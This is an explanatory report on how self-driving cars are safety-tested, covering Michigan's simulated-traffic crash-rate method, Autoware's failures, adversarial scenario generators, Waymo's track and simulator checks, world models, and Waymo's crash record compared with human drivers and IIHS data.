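Recordings of everyday driving contain very few crashes, so simulated traffic based on them may not crash at a realistic rate. In the latest version of the Michigan method, from October 2026, Liu and colleagues add human error. They start from a US crash survey that attributes about 41% of crashes to recognition errors, such as not noticing another car, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor control of the vehicle, and 7% to sleep.

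The simulation represents errors by giving every driver a small chance, at each time step, of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. A driver who overlooks a car in the next lane may cut in front of it. The same mechanism produces red-light running, dangerous left turns and conflicts at roundabouts.

The program then compares the simulated frequency of each crash type with real records. It multiplies the probability of each kind of error by a factor between 0.5 and 2, chosen to make the total mismatch as small as possible. For example, if rear-end crashes are 30% too rare and one kind of error causes nearly all of them, the program makes that error about 1.4 times as likely. It repeats this several times, because crashes increase in proportion to errors only when the changes are small.

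Liu and colleagues applied this to a virtual copy of Mcity, the university's test track, which has a main road, six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. The mix of crash types and locations was also similar to that in Ann Arbor, the city around the track.

The agreement is limited evidence that the model is accurate, because the researchers had tuned the errors to crash statistics. They had no real data for checking traffic density, speeds or waiting times at the lights. A model can also produce the right number of crashes from the wrong kinds of driver error. A driver who never saw the other car behaves differently in the last seconds from one who saw it and misjudged the gap.

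Outsiders can examine the simulator, unlike Waymo's private scenario database. *TeraSim* (2025) describes it as open-source software that connects to other simulators and driving systems through plug-ins.

### Fourteen basic skills

Liu and colleagues begin with a Behavioral Competency Test of 14 basic skills, such as responding to a cut-in or turning left across traffic. It resembles a driving test for people and includes easy cases as well as hard ones, partly because many automated vehicle crashes happen in ordinary conditions. The 14 skills relate to crash types that made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the county around Ann Arbor in 2021. The test doesn't use importance sampling, and a vehicle either passes or fails.

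For the cut-in, the researchers took 11,701 examples from a public driving dataset. They sorted combinations of gap and relative speed by how hard the tested car would have to brake to avoid a collision:

| Braking needed (metres per second squared) | Risk level | Used in the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.27 | Trivial | No |
| 0.27 to 1.96 | Low | Yes |
| 1.96 to 4.41 | Medium | Yes |
| 4.41 to 7.06 | High | Yes, with more cases |
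| Above 7.06 | Unavoidable crash | No |

The 14 skills together have 783 cases. The software doesn't behave the same way every time, so each case runs three times, and one collision in any run fails the whole skill. Three runs can still miss an occasional fault. A car that crashes in 10% of its attempts at a case would pass all three runs 73% of the time.

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system, and it passed 6 of the 14 skills. The table gives eight examples. They acknowledge that Autoware.Universe may not match a commercial robotaxi system like Waymo's.

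| Skill | Cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a cut-in | 36 | 0% |
| Pedestrian on a marked crossing | 50 | 0% |
| Unprotected left turn | 91 | 2.6% |
| Joining a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% |
| Vehicle joining the roundabout ahead | 74 | 46% |
| Vehicle turning left across the car's path | 99 | 56% |
| Oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Pedestrian crossing away from a marked crossing | 33 | 79% |

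The failures vary widely in seriousness. Autoware failed the unprotected left turn because of 7 collisions in 273 runs. When pedestrians stepped into the road away from a marked crossing, it hit them in 78 of 99 runs, although its normal speed in that test was only about 11 mph. The researchers had given the software the true position of everyone around it, so the pedestrian collisions must come from prediction, planning or control rather than detection.

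A pass doesn't always mean good driving either. Autoware overreacted in 81% of the cut-in runs. In 71% of the runs at marked crossings, it waited several seconds after the pedestrian had left its path. On a busy road, such caution could lead to a rear-end collision.

Liu and colleagues also calculate how confident a tester can be that a car has the skill if it passes every case. They assume that a car which passes one case will also pass similar ones, and they use a narrower range of similar cases when the case is harder. In the cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure within that range to zero. The resulting confidence is reliable only if this assumption holds, and software can fail in a very narrow range of positions, as their second test found at a roundabout.

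### Autoware's crash rate

The Driving Intelligence Test uses importance sampling to measure a crash rate. The car drives full laps of the virtual Mcity while the program makes the most critical vehicle more dangerous. Because the driving is continuous, the test also counts crashes the car brings on itself, for example by staying in another driver's blind spot. Waymo's comparison with NIEON misses such mistakes.

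Liu and colleagues estimate from about 3,500 simulated laps that Autoware crashes 3.01 times per 1,000 miles. That is about 1,000 times the human rate of 3 per million miles. The human rate comes from crash records, which leave out many minor collisions, whereas the simulation also counts impacts below 5 mph. This difference may exaggerate the gap, but it is very unlikely to explain a factor of 1,000.

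A car this unsafe didn't need an accelerated test, because it would crash about once every 330 miles in natural simulated traffic, and 10,000 miles would be enough to estimate that rate to within 30%. A car as safe as a human driver would need about 10 million miles for the same precision. The study therefore shows that the method can identify a very poor car, but not that it can tell a good robotaxi from a slightly worse one. The result is also fairly old, since Liu and colleagues reported the same crash rate in a 2025 version of the study.

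Developers may learn more from the faults behind the crashes than from the crash rate. In one roundabout, another car moved slightly into Autoware's path as it entered. Autoware planned a new path to keep its distance, hit an unknown software error and stayed where it was. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, so a few fixed roundabout scenarios could easily have missed it. The researchers reported the fault and Autoware's developers corrected it.

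In the same test, Autoware failed to slow down for drivers who were clearly about to enter a roundabout without giving way. It also stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights. Autoware's manual already listed that limitation.

The roundabout fault shows that simulated traffic can reveal a hazard that nobody had written down. The hazard involved only ordinary cars on an ordinary road, in a combination no one had thought to test. Simulated traffic is well suited to finding such combinations, but it can't produce an object or behaviour that the traffic model doesn't contain.

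### Scenarios built to cause crashes

Many other researchers look for crashes without trying to estimate how often they would occur. In adversarial testing, a program controls one or more road users and is designed to make the tested car crash. When Feng and colleagues let a network control eight vehicles, three of them boxed in the tested car and caused a crash. One cut in from the front right, one moved over from behind on the left, and the third accelerated from behind on the right. A developer may learn something from that crash, but its relevance depends on how often real drivers would behave this way.

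Generative methods learn from recorded traffic and produce new scenes like it. For example, a diffusion model starts with random motion and refines it step by step into a plausible path, and researchers can steer those steps towards a collision. Other projects use a language model to turn a written description into a scenario that a simulator can run.

Zhou and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of scenario generation and 10 earlier surveys, and found no standard measure of a scenario's quality or relevance. They warn that a scenario written by a language model can make sense as text but require a movement no vehicle could perform.

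A simulated crash can be unrealistic even when the vehicles move realistically. In real crashes, drivers often notice the danger and brake before impact. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared reconstructed crashes with the output of two earlier generators, STRIVE and LD-scene. The attacking vehicles in the generated crashes mostly kept accelerating into the conflict and showed little emergency response. A tested car may crash in such a scenario because the other driver didn't brake when a real driver would have.

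Peng and colleagues' alternative, CrashSim, uses a small library of real crashes. An AI model identifies a conflict that could develop in an ordinary traffic scene. CrashSim then finds a similar real crash, adapts its timing and relative motion to the new road, and uses the result to guide a diffusion model. The researchers produced more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes this way, with a mix of crash types that broadly follows US statistics. Five planning programs differed more on these scenarios than on the original recordings.

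That mix still isn't enough to calculate a crash rate. It gives the proportion of crashes that are rear-end collisions, for example, but not how many miles are driven for each one. It also reflects the mistakes of human drivers rather than those of a self-driving car.

Testers can also select cases from real driving instead of generating them. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose cases from a very large study of everyday driving to build a set that represents normal conditions but also includes high-risk corner cases.

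### Crashes no driver could avoid

A program that earns a reward for every collision may learn to swerve into the side of the tested car at the last moment. Counting such crashes reveals little about the tested car's driving. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) separate these crashes from ones that better driving would have prevented. They replay each crash with the attacking car on the same path but replace the tested car with a model of the careful and competent driver in UN Regulation No. 157. They attribute the crash to the tested car only if the model driver avoids it.

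They applied this check to three existing kinds of generator and to their own, CARS, which trains its attackers to create conflicts that good driving could resolve.

| Generator | Crashes the model driver would avoid | Share of the attacker's motion beyond physical limits |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 13% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

The model driver would also have failed to avoid more than nine in ten of STRIVE's crashes. A developer who tried to fix the software after each one would waste most of the effort, and might make the car brake for threats that don't exist in real traffic.

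The choice of model driver changes how many crashes count as avoidable. For CARS, the share was 79.7% with a Japanese model of a careful driver and 97.1% with a set of safe-distance rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and a colleague had proposed. 73.8% of the crashes were avoidable under all three standards, and a developer could reasonably start with those.

The share also fell to 57.5% at German roundabouts. The main model driver can brake but can't steer, so it may label a crash unavoidable when a small swerve would have prevented it. The attacker follows the same path whatever the model driver does, although a real driver might react. Xiao and colleagues tested one attacker at a time and only vehicles, so the method doesn't yet cover pedestrians or cyclists.

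A properly weighted crash rate doesn't need this kind of attribution. Unavoidable crashes happen in real traffic too, and importance sampling counts them at their natural frequency. Human drivers in the same traffic would also have them, so including them doesn't bias the comparison between human drivers and self-driving cars. Attribution is more useful for helping a developer decide which simulated crashes to fix.

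### Errors in the traffic model

The Michigan estimates are unbiased relative to the simulated natural traffic, which may differ from traffic on real roads. Suppose the dangerous cut-ins in the earlier example really occur once in 50,000 miles, twice as often as in the simulation. The car's true crash rate is then 4 per million miles, but the test will still give about 2, and running more tests will only narrow the margin of error around that figure.

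Errors can also build up over a drive, because its weight is calculated by multiplying one factor for each altered moment. If the model's estimate of the dangerous action's natural probability is 10% too high at each of 20 altered moments, the weight is 6.7 times too large. Altering only a few moments limits both this error and the noise.

The rarest behaviour is the hardest to model. A record of 35 million miles would contain about 350 examples of something that happens once in 100,000 miles, but probably none of something that happens once in a billion miles. An event missing from the model has a natural probability of zero, so its weight is zero too. A tester could add a mattress falling off a lorry and watch the car hit it every time, but those crashes would add nothing to the estimated rate without a separate estimate of how often mattresses fall off lorries.

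The published tests leave out much of what makes driving difficult. Feng and colleagues cite a standard description of driving scenarios with six layers, including weather, temporary road changes and digital information, but their study mainly varied two others, the road layout and the moving objects. The Autoware test assumed dry daytime conditions and a 30 mph speed limit, and the program made only other vehicles more dangerous. Its crash rate therefore doesn't cover snow, darkened traffic lights or an unusual object in the road.

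The simulation also did not test how well Autoware detects other road users, which is an equally large gap. Autoware received their exact positions, so a white trailer against a bright sky would have been as easy to detect as any other vehicle. Liu and colleagues suggest adding simulated sensor data, but the images would have to be realistic enough to cause the same mistakes as real ones.

Such mistakes could easily cause most crashes. Suppose a car crashes twice per million miles because of other drivers' cut-ins, as in the first example, and its perception system also misses one stationary lorry in its path every 100,000 miles. If each miss leads to a crash, that adds 10 crashes per million miles. A test that supplies perfect positions would give a rate of 2 crashes per million miles, when the true rate is 12.

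## Track tests and the check on simulation

On a closed track, a car has to find other road users with its own cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The Autoware simulations skipped that step by supplying exact positions. A track test also involves real tyres and brakes, and real delays between a sensor reading and the car's response.

Track tests are slow. Kusano and colleagues describe how Waymo's crews first rehearse each scenario with only one road user moving at a time. The crews also mark the last point at which the car can brake and a line that nobody else may cross. If a crew could finish a scenario every 15 minutes, the 13,000 scenarios in the battery for San Francisco and Phoenix would take 81 working weeks of 40 hours. Waymo wants results within several weeks of choosing a software version, so a track can handle only tens or hundreds of scenarios.

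The equipment also limits track tests. Where a collision is possible, testers use soft dummies of people and cars, some on low robotic platforms. Waymo's testers found that the platform under their dummy car couldn't brake harder than 0.5 g without damaging its wheels or making the runs hard to repeat. That is less than the 0.774 g at which the model driver in the UN regulation brakes.

### Driver-assistance tests on a driverless car

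*Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* (Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo put its Level 4 car through existing tests for driver assistance. The researchers chose some of the hardest tests from Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, and from a draft NHTSA procedure for traffic-jam assistance. These tests are meant to force a last-moment reaction, but Waymo's car often slowed early enough that it didn't need one.

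| Test | What the car did | What the testers changed |
|---|---|---|
| A child dummy comes out from behind two parked cars | Detected the dummy before it went behind the cars, and slowed | Added two more vehicles and blocked the view beneath them |
| A cyclist dummy comes out from behind parked vehicles | Detected it over, between and under the vehicles, and slowed | Added a taller vehicle and blocked the view beneath |
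| The car ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary one | Detected the stationary car over the roof of the one ahead, and slowed | Used a taller vehicle in front |
| A car cuts in and brakes | Needed only gentle braking | Cut the gap from 7.5 metres to 6, then to 3 |

The car was slowing for the junction, so the testers also removed a side road and a stop sign from its digital map and covered the signs on the track. The car touched no target in any run, before or after the changes.

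Schnelle and colleagues conclude that such track tests can't be applied to a Level 4 car without changes, and may not be worth adapting. They recommend Waymo's simulation-based battery instead. All of them worked for Waymo, which has an interest in that conclusion. Outsiders can run a published track test and compare companies, but they can't rerun Waymo's private scenarios.

Their evidence supports part of the conclusion. A test of emergency braking measures very little if the car never has to brake hard, and, as they acknowledge, editing the map for a test creates an opportunity to manipulate the result. But slowing early for a child who is about to disappear behind a parked car is good driving, and a rating scheme could reward it, which Waymo's comparison with NIEON can't do. The results are better evidence that these tests are too easy to reveal differences between good driverless cars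 than that track tests in general have little use.

The clean record is also limited evidence of safety. The tests covered about two dozen combinations of scenario, speed and braking. Even if these were a random sample of such conflicts, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about 12%. Schnelle and colleagues calculated the worst injury each test could cause if the car did nothing to avoid a crash. None of the tests between two cars carried a high probability of severe injury, mainly because the equipment and the track ruled out more violent conflicts.

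### Waymo's check on its own simulator

Every result in Waymo's test battery comes from simulation, even when the sensor data come from a track. To imitate delays on the road, the simulator gives each part of the car's software a processing time that the real car exceeds in only 5% of cases.

Before each launch of a driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with the software it plans to release. A test driver sits at the wheel but lets the car continue even if it is about to hit something. Waymo therefore uses only scenarios with soft pedestrian and cyclist dummies. The simulator has to meet two conditions:

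- It must produce at least as many collisions as the track.
- In most scenarios, the simulated car must be level with the real one or ahead of it at the same moment.

A car that is further ahead has usually braked later or more gently, so both conditions are meant to make any error count against Waymo's car. This is a sensible aim, and Kusano and colleagues say the simulator gives a conservative count of collisions, but they don't publish the counts. The first condition is also weaker than it looks, because if the car hits nothing on the track, even a simulator that never produces a collision will meet it.

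Comparing totals can also hide mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car hits a dummy in 4 of the 70 scenarios on the track and in 5 in simulation. The simulator meets the condition. But if only one scenario ends in a collision both on the track and in simulation, the simulator has missed three of the four real collisions and produced four that didn't happen on the track.

The check also leaves out the 52% of the test battery in which the possible conflict is with a vehicle, including the high-speed and light rail scenarios. Those scenarios use artificial sensor data and depend most on the simulator's accuracy. Slower conflicts with vehicles would be easier to add, since Schnelle and colleagues used a dummy car that a test vehicle can safely hit.

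Between repeated simulation runs, collision results usually vary by no more than 1.5% of a group's scenarios, and serious injury results vary by 0.6%. This consistency is useful for comparing two software versions, but it does not show that the simulator is accurate, because a simulator with brakes that are always slightly too good would be just as repeatable.

### A Tesla and a Lincoln at Mcity

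The Michigan researchers also ran their two tests on the physical Mcity track. For the test of basic skills, Liu and colleagues used a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, which required a supervising driver. They tested how the car responded to a vehicle turning left across its path and to a pedestrian crossing the road outside a marked crossing, two skills that Autoware had failed in simulation. A dummy car and a dummy child moved on robotic platforms, timed to the Tesla's position and speed. The Tesla relied only on its own sensors.

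It passed all ten cases, five for each skill, whereas Autoware had run 99 cases for one skill and 33 for the other in simulation. Five cases are too few to show that a car has a skill, because a car that fails a quarter of such cases would still pass all five 24% of the time.

For the test with continuous traffic, Liu and colleagues used a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware. The Lincoln was the only moving vehicle on the track, and a computer simulated the surrounding traffic. As in the simulations, the software received the exact position of every other vehicle, so the test covered the car's steering and brakes but not its ability to detect anything. Over several laps the car had various crashes, including one with a virtual car that ran a red light. Liu and colleagues call these crashes consistent with the simulated ones, but they give no track crash rate to compare with the simulated rate.

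The Michigan team says its aim was to show that the tests can be run on real cars. The results support this but are too limited to rate either car. The Tesla runs also weaken one of Waymo's objections to outside testing. Schnelle and colleagues argue that a track test is hard to time without access to the car's planned path, but the Michigan team timed its tests without that access by attaching a satellite positioning unit to the Tesla.

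### How well simulated results carry over

If a simulator is easier than the real world, a car can pass its tests and then fail on the road, while a simulator that is too hard makes engineers spend time on failures that would never happen. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviewed 235 studies of differences between simulation and the real world. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions.

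This is a serious gap in the research, because a more realistic picture doesn't necessarily give a more accurate verdict. The software may ignore a visible difference in road colour, while an invisible timing error may change the result if the car is close to a collision. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend running the same scenarios in simulation and on a track, then reporting how often the two disagree in each direction. In the invented example with 70 scenarios, a table of these disagreements would show the three missed collisions that can't be seen in the totals.

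Some failures don't carry over even between different kinds of physical test. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared pure simulation, two mixtures of real and virtual testing, and fully real tests, using a small model vehicle indoors. It found conditions in which a failure in one setting didn't occur in another, and traced the differences to the sensors, the vehicle's movement or the software's behaviour. A model vehicle has different tyres, brakes and sensors from a full-size car, so the study is better evidence that such mismatches exist than of how common they are.

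### World models

Some developers now run simulations with a world model, a neural network trained largely on video that generates what the car's sensors would record next as the car moves. Waymo (2026) introduced one in February, in *The Waymo World Model*. It is based on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind, and produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather or the road layout, or describe a new scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

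World models could fill an important gap by generating objects that were never recorded, which a traffic model based on recordings can't do. But the lack of recordings also makes the results hard to check. If Waymo's fleet has never encountered an elephant, Waymo has no lidar recording of one to compare with the generated version. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation.

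Realistic video can also be a poor guide to whether a world model responds correctly to the car. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) gave two open models the same 400 driving clips and commanded a manoeuvre in each. They then used a separate program to work out what the car in the generated video had done.

| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
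|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Videos ending within 3 m of the commanded end point | 8% | 28% |
| Longest period with an average error of at most 1.8 m, half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced the more realistic video but followed commands less well. If a tested car swerved to avoid a cyclist, Vista might show it continuing almost straight, and the resulting collision wouldn't be evidence of how the car drives. The last row is also discouraging for emergency tests. At NIEON's maximum braking, a car doing 30 mph needs about 1.6 seconds to stop, on top of its response time.

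Oefinger and colleagues trace the problem to training data. Most recordings show ordinary driving, so a model has few examples of what follows a violent swerve or an emergency stop. They propose that developers rely on a world model's results only within stated conditions and for a stated length of time, after showing that driving systems that do well in the model under those conditions also do well on the road. They measured two research models, and Waymo's may be much better.

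*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), one of two more encouraging studies from November 2026, is the carmaker's own account of its simulator. It compares six versions of the company's driving software in simulation and in real cars. The two rankings matched for hazardous lane changes and for late braking, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. The minus signs probably mean that versions with higher simulated scores had fewer such events on the road. But with only six versions, the 95% range for the stronger correlation runs from about −0.24 to −0.99. A correct ranking also doesn't guarantee a correct failure rate, because a simulator that missed nine in ten of every version's failures would still rank the versions correctly.

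*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compared the plans that driving software made from real camera images with those it made from a simulator's versions of the same images. The decisions to go or stop matched in 99.0% of frames, and the planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres. This is good evidence that the simulated images are adequate where a recording exists, but weaker evidence about what happens once the car leaves the recorded path. The 1% of disagreements could also matter a great deal if they fall mainly in dangerous moments.

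### Official criteria and the remaining doubt

Regulators now expect developers to justify their simulators. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists validated virtual test environments among the requirements of the UN's June 2026 regulation. The proposal for a parallel global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), calls for track and real-world testing in addition to virtual testing.

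According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, earlier UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios compared. Euro NCAP's protocol for virtual tests also requires physical checks, but its set procedure allows simulations to assume perfect perception. A pass under that protocol therefore doesn't show that the car can detect a white trailer against a bright sky.

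*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) argues that test results count as evidence in a safety case only if the developer has also validated the tools behind them, including the scenario database, the track equipment and the simulator. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) examined five approaches to judging a simulation's credibility and found that they rely largely on self-reported information, with few ways to verify it independently. All five were also designed for single models, whereas a driving simulator combines models of sensors, vehicles and people.

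Simulator errors matter more when a car passes a battery like Waymo's by a small margin. Suppose the simulator and the track had agreed in all 70 repeated scenarios, and that these were a random sample of the battery. By the rule of three, the simulator could still be wrong in up to about 4% of scenarios, or 16 in an average group of 370. Errors on that scale could reverse the result if Waymo's car had five fewer collisions than NIEON in a group, but not if it had 50 fewer. Waymo hasn't published its margins, so readers can't tell which case applies.

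Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest treating a verdict as unresolved when a plausible simulator error could change it, and using these cases to decide what to test physically. Waymo could do this by choosing its 70 track scenarios from the groups with the narrowest margins, including those with vehicles.

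## Crash records of driverless fleets

A fleet's crash record doesn't depend on the accuracy of a simulator. Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver in the car) through June 2026. The company compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes involving | Waymo's cars | Human drivers (expected) | Difference |
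|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | 437 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | About 3 | 58 | −95% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | −82% |

The totals in the first three rows follow from Waymo's percentages and its figures for crashes avoided.

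### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The figures for human drivers are based on police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways because the company has driven too little there for a comparison. They then make three adjustments.

The first adjustment is for location. Robotaxis spend much of their time in dense districts, which have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. The researchers divide each area into small map cells and weight the human crash rate in each cell by how much Waymo drives there. They can't do the same for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

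The second adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police have no record of 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers divide the recorded injury-crash rate for human drivers by 0.68. Without this step, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. They don't adjust the rates for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, although people probably fail to report some of those too.

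The third adjustment is for the unit of measurement. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles, and both vehicles' miles count towards the human total. Waymo counts only its own miles, so it has to compare its crash rate with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes per mile. Nationally, there are 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo with the first figure would make its cars look much worse than they are.

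Waymo's researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. An early comparison covered 7.1 million miles and found 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark. Their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles, adjusted for location and compared crashes by type. At today's benchmark rate, human drivers would have had only about 12 serious crashes in that distance, so the paper had much less evidence on serious injuries than the current record provides.

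### An outside check

The most useful independent comparison is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, which included very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot.

After duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases where a human was driving were removed, 736 crashes remained from July 2021 to December 2024. Each crash was judged from its description on whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 159 crashes, or 22%, met that standard, even with doubtful cases included. Waymo cars with no human driver were involved in 64 of the 159, over about 50 million miles of driving.

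Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities, a reduction of 68% (95% range: 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% rarer. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but it had only two crashes there.

The study's data can also be used to check Waymo's benchmark. Teoh and colleagues used the crash rate for each whole urban region and did not adjust for where Waymo drives or for unreported crashes. The table compares Waymo's own benchmark with their human injury rates divided by 0.68, as Waymo does. All figures are injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS rates stop in 2024.

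| City | IIHS human rate | Adjusted for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

The two benchmarks almost match in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is more than three times as high in San Francisco. San Francisco accounts for only 30% of the miles but over half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers, so using the region-wide rates would lower the reduction in injury crashes across the four cities from 82% to about 68%.

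Some adjustment is clearly right, since the IIHS region includes Oakland and many suburbs, while Waymo at the time operated mainly in San Francisco. But the size of the adjustment depends on estimates of how far people drive in each small area, which are harder to verify than a regional total. The benefit is large with either benchmark, but the exact percentage is much less certain than the narrow statistical ranges suggest.

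### Criticism and Waymo's replies

Quartz, summarising a *Los Angeles Times* report, says critics want more independent evaluation because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo replies that it publishes its mileage, the benchmark data and a list of the federal crash reports it used, so that anyone can repeat the calculation. Repeating the calculation checks the arithmetic but not the data behind it. Even the IIHS study relied on Waymo's own mileage and on crash descriptions written by the companies. Two of its three researchers had also worked with Waymo staff on a checklist for such comparisons.

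Another objection is that average human drivers are a low standard, because they include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a car "safe". Waymo says it wants to measure the effect on today's roads, and that it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It does cite an insurance study, carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that also compared its cars with newer human-driven cars with better safety equipment. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injury than those cars.

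Empty cars also affect the comparison. A human-driven car always has someone inside who could be hurt, but 31 of Waymo's 64 cars in the IIHS comparison were empty. Of the crashes with an empty car, 81% caused only property damage, against 55% of those with passengers. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that deploy an airbag are also down by 82%. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the difference.

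Empty miles could add to traffic. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 carried no passenger. Waymo says it would have to increase total driving by over 80% to cause a net rise in crashes. The true threshold is higher, because with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile it replaced before injury crashes rose.

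### Which crashes remain

The largest reduction is at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. Waymo's collision avoidance battery covers this kind of conflict in detail, though a crash record can't show how much of the improvement came from the battery.

Rear-end collisions fell by only 48%, from 169 to 88, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of these collisions, the other driver probably hit Waymo's car. Among the two-vehicle rear-end crashes in the IIHS study, Waymo's car was hit in 13 and hit the other vehicle in 2.

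Waymo's battery doesn't penalise a car for braking so hard that another vehicle hits it from behind, so a high rate of such crashes would have been a warning sign. The IIHS study found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, although there were so few crashes that the true rates could be about equal.

Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, and human drivers would have had 13. That difference is too small to rule out chance.

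### How much three serious crashes can show

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on about three events, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Given chance variation, a count of three could plausibly come from an expected count of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99%. This is strong evidence of a large benefit, as long as the count is complete.

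Waymo's count of serious-injury crashes may be incomplete, because the company needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious and lists the case as "unknown" until it gets one. Waymo's page gave a 92% reduction in these crashes in March 2026, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% in June. Both figures imply about three serious crashes. The percentage rose because the cars kept driving while the count stayed the same, which could be because the fleet is very safe or because paperwork is slow. If three pending cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 90%.

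The figures for individual cities are less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

The evidence on deaths is weaker still. Waymo has driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet with no deaths would need, but it reports fatal crashes only as part of its figure for serious crashes. It says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

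In the IIHS data, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. As a rough comparison, human drivers at that rate would have had about six fatal crashes in Waymo's 271 million miles. If none of Waymo's three serious crashes was fatal, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on its fatal-crash rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles, half the human rate. If all three were fatal, the record would be only weak evidence that Waymo is safer, because a fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of three or fewer fatal crashes.

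The IIHS study found no deaths in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. A fleet with the same death rate per mile as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of no deaths over that distance.

### Other operators

No comparable crash rate exists for other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Other companies publish no mileage figures or, according to Teoh and colleagues, very limited ones.

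The federal data contain 53 crashes for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, of which 10 were serious enough that someone might have reported them to the police. Without Zoox's mileage, these counts don't show whether its record is good or bad. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had 141 crashes, and 35% of them met the same standard, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise's crashes may have been more severe, or it may have had fewer minor ones.

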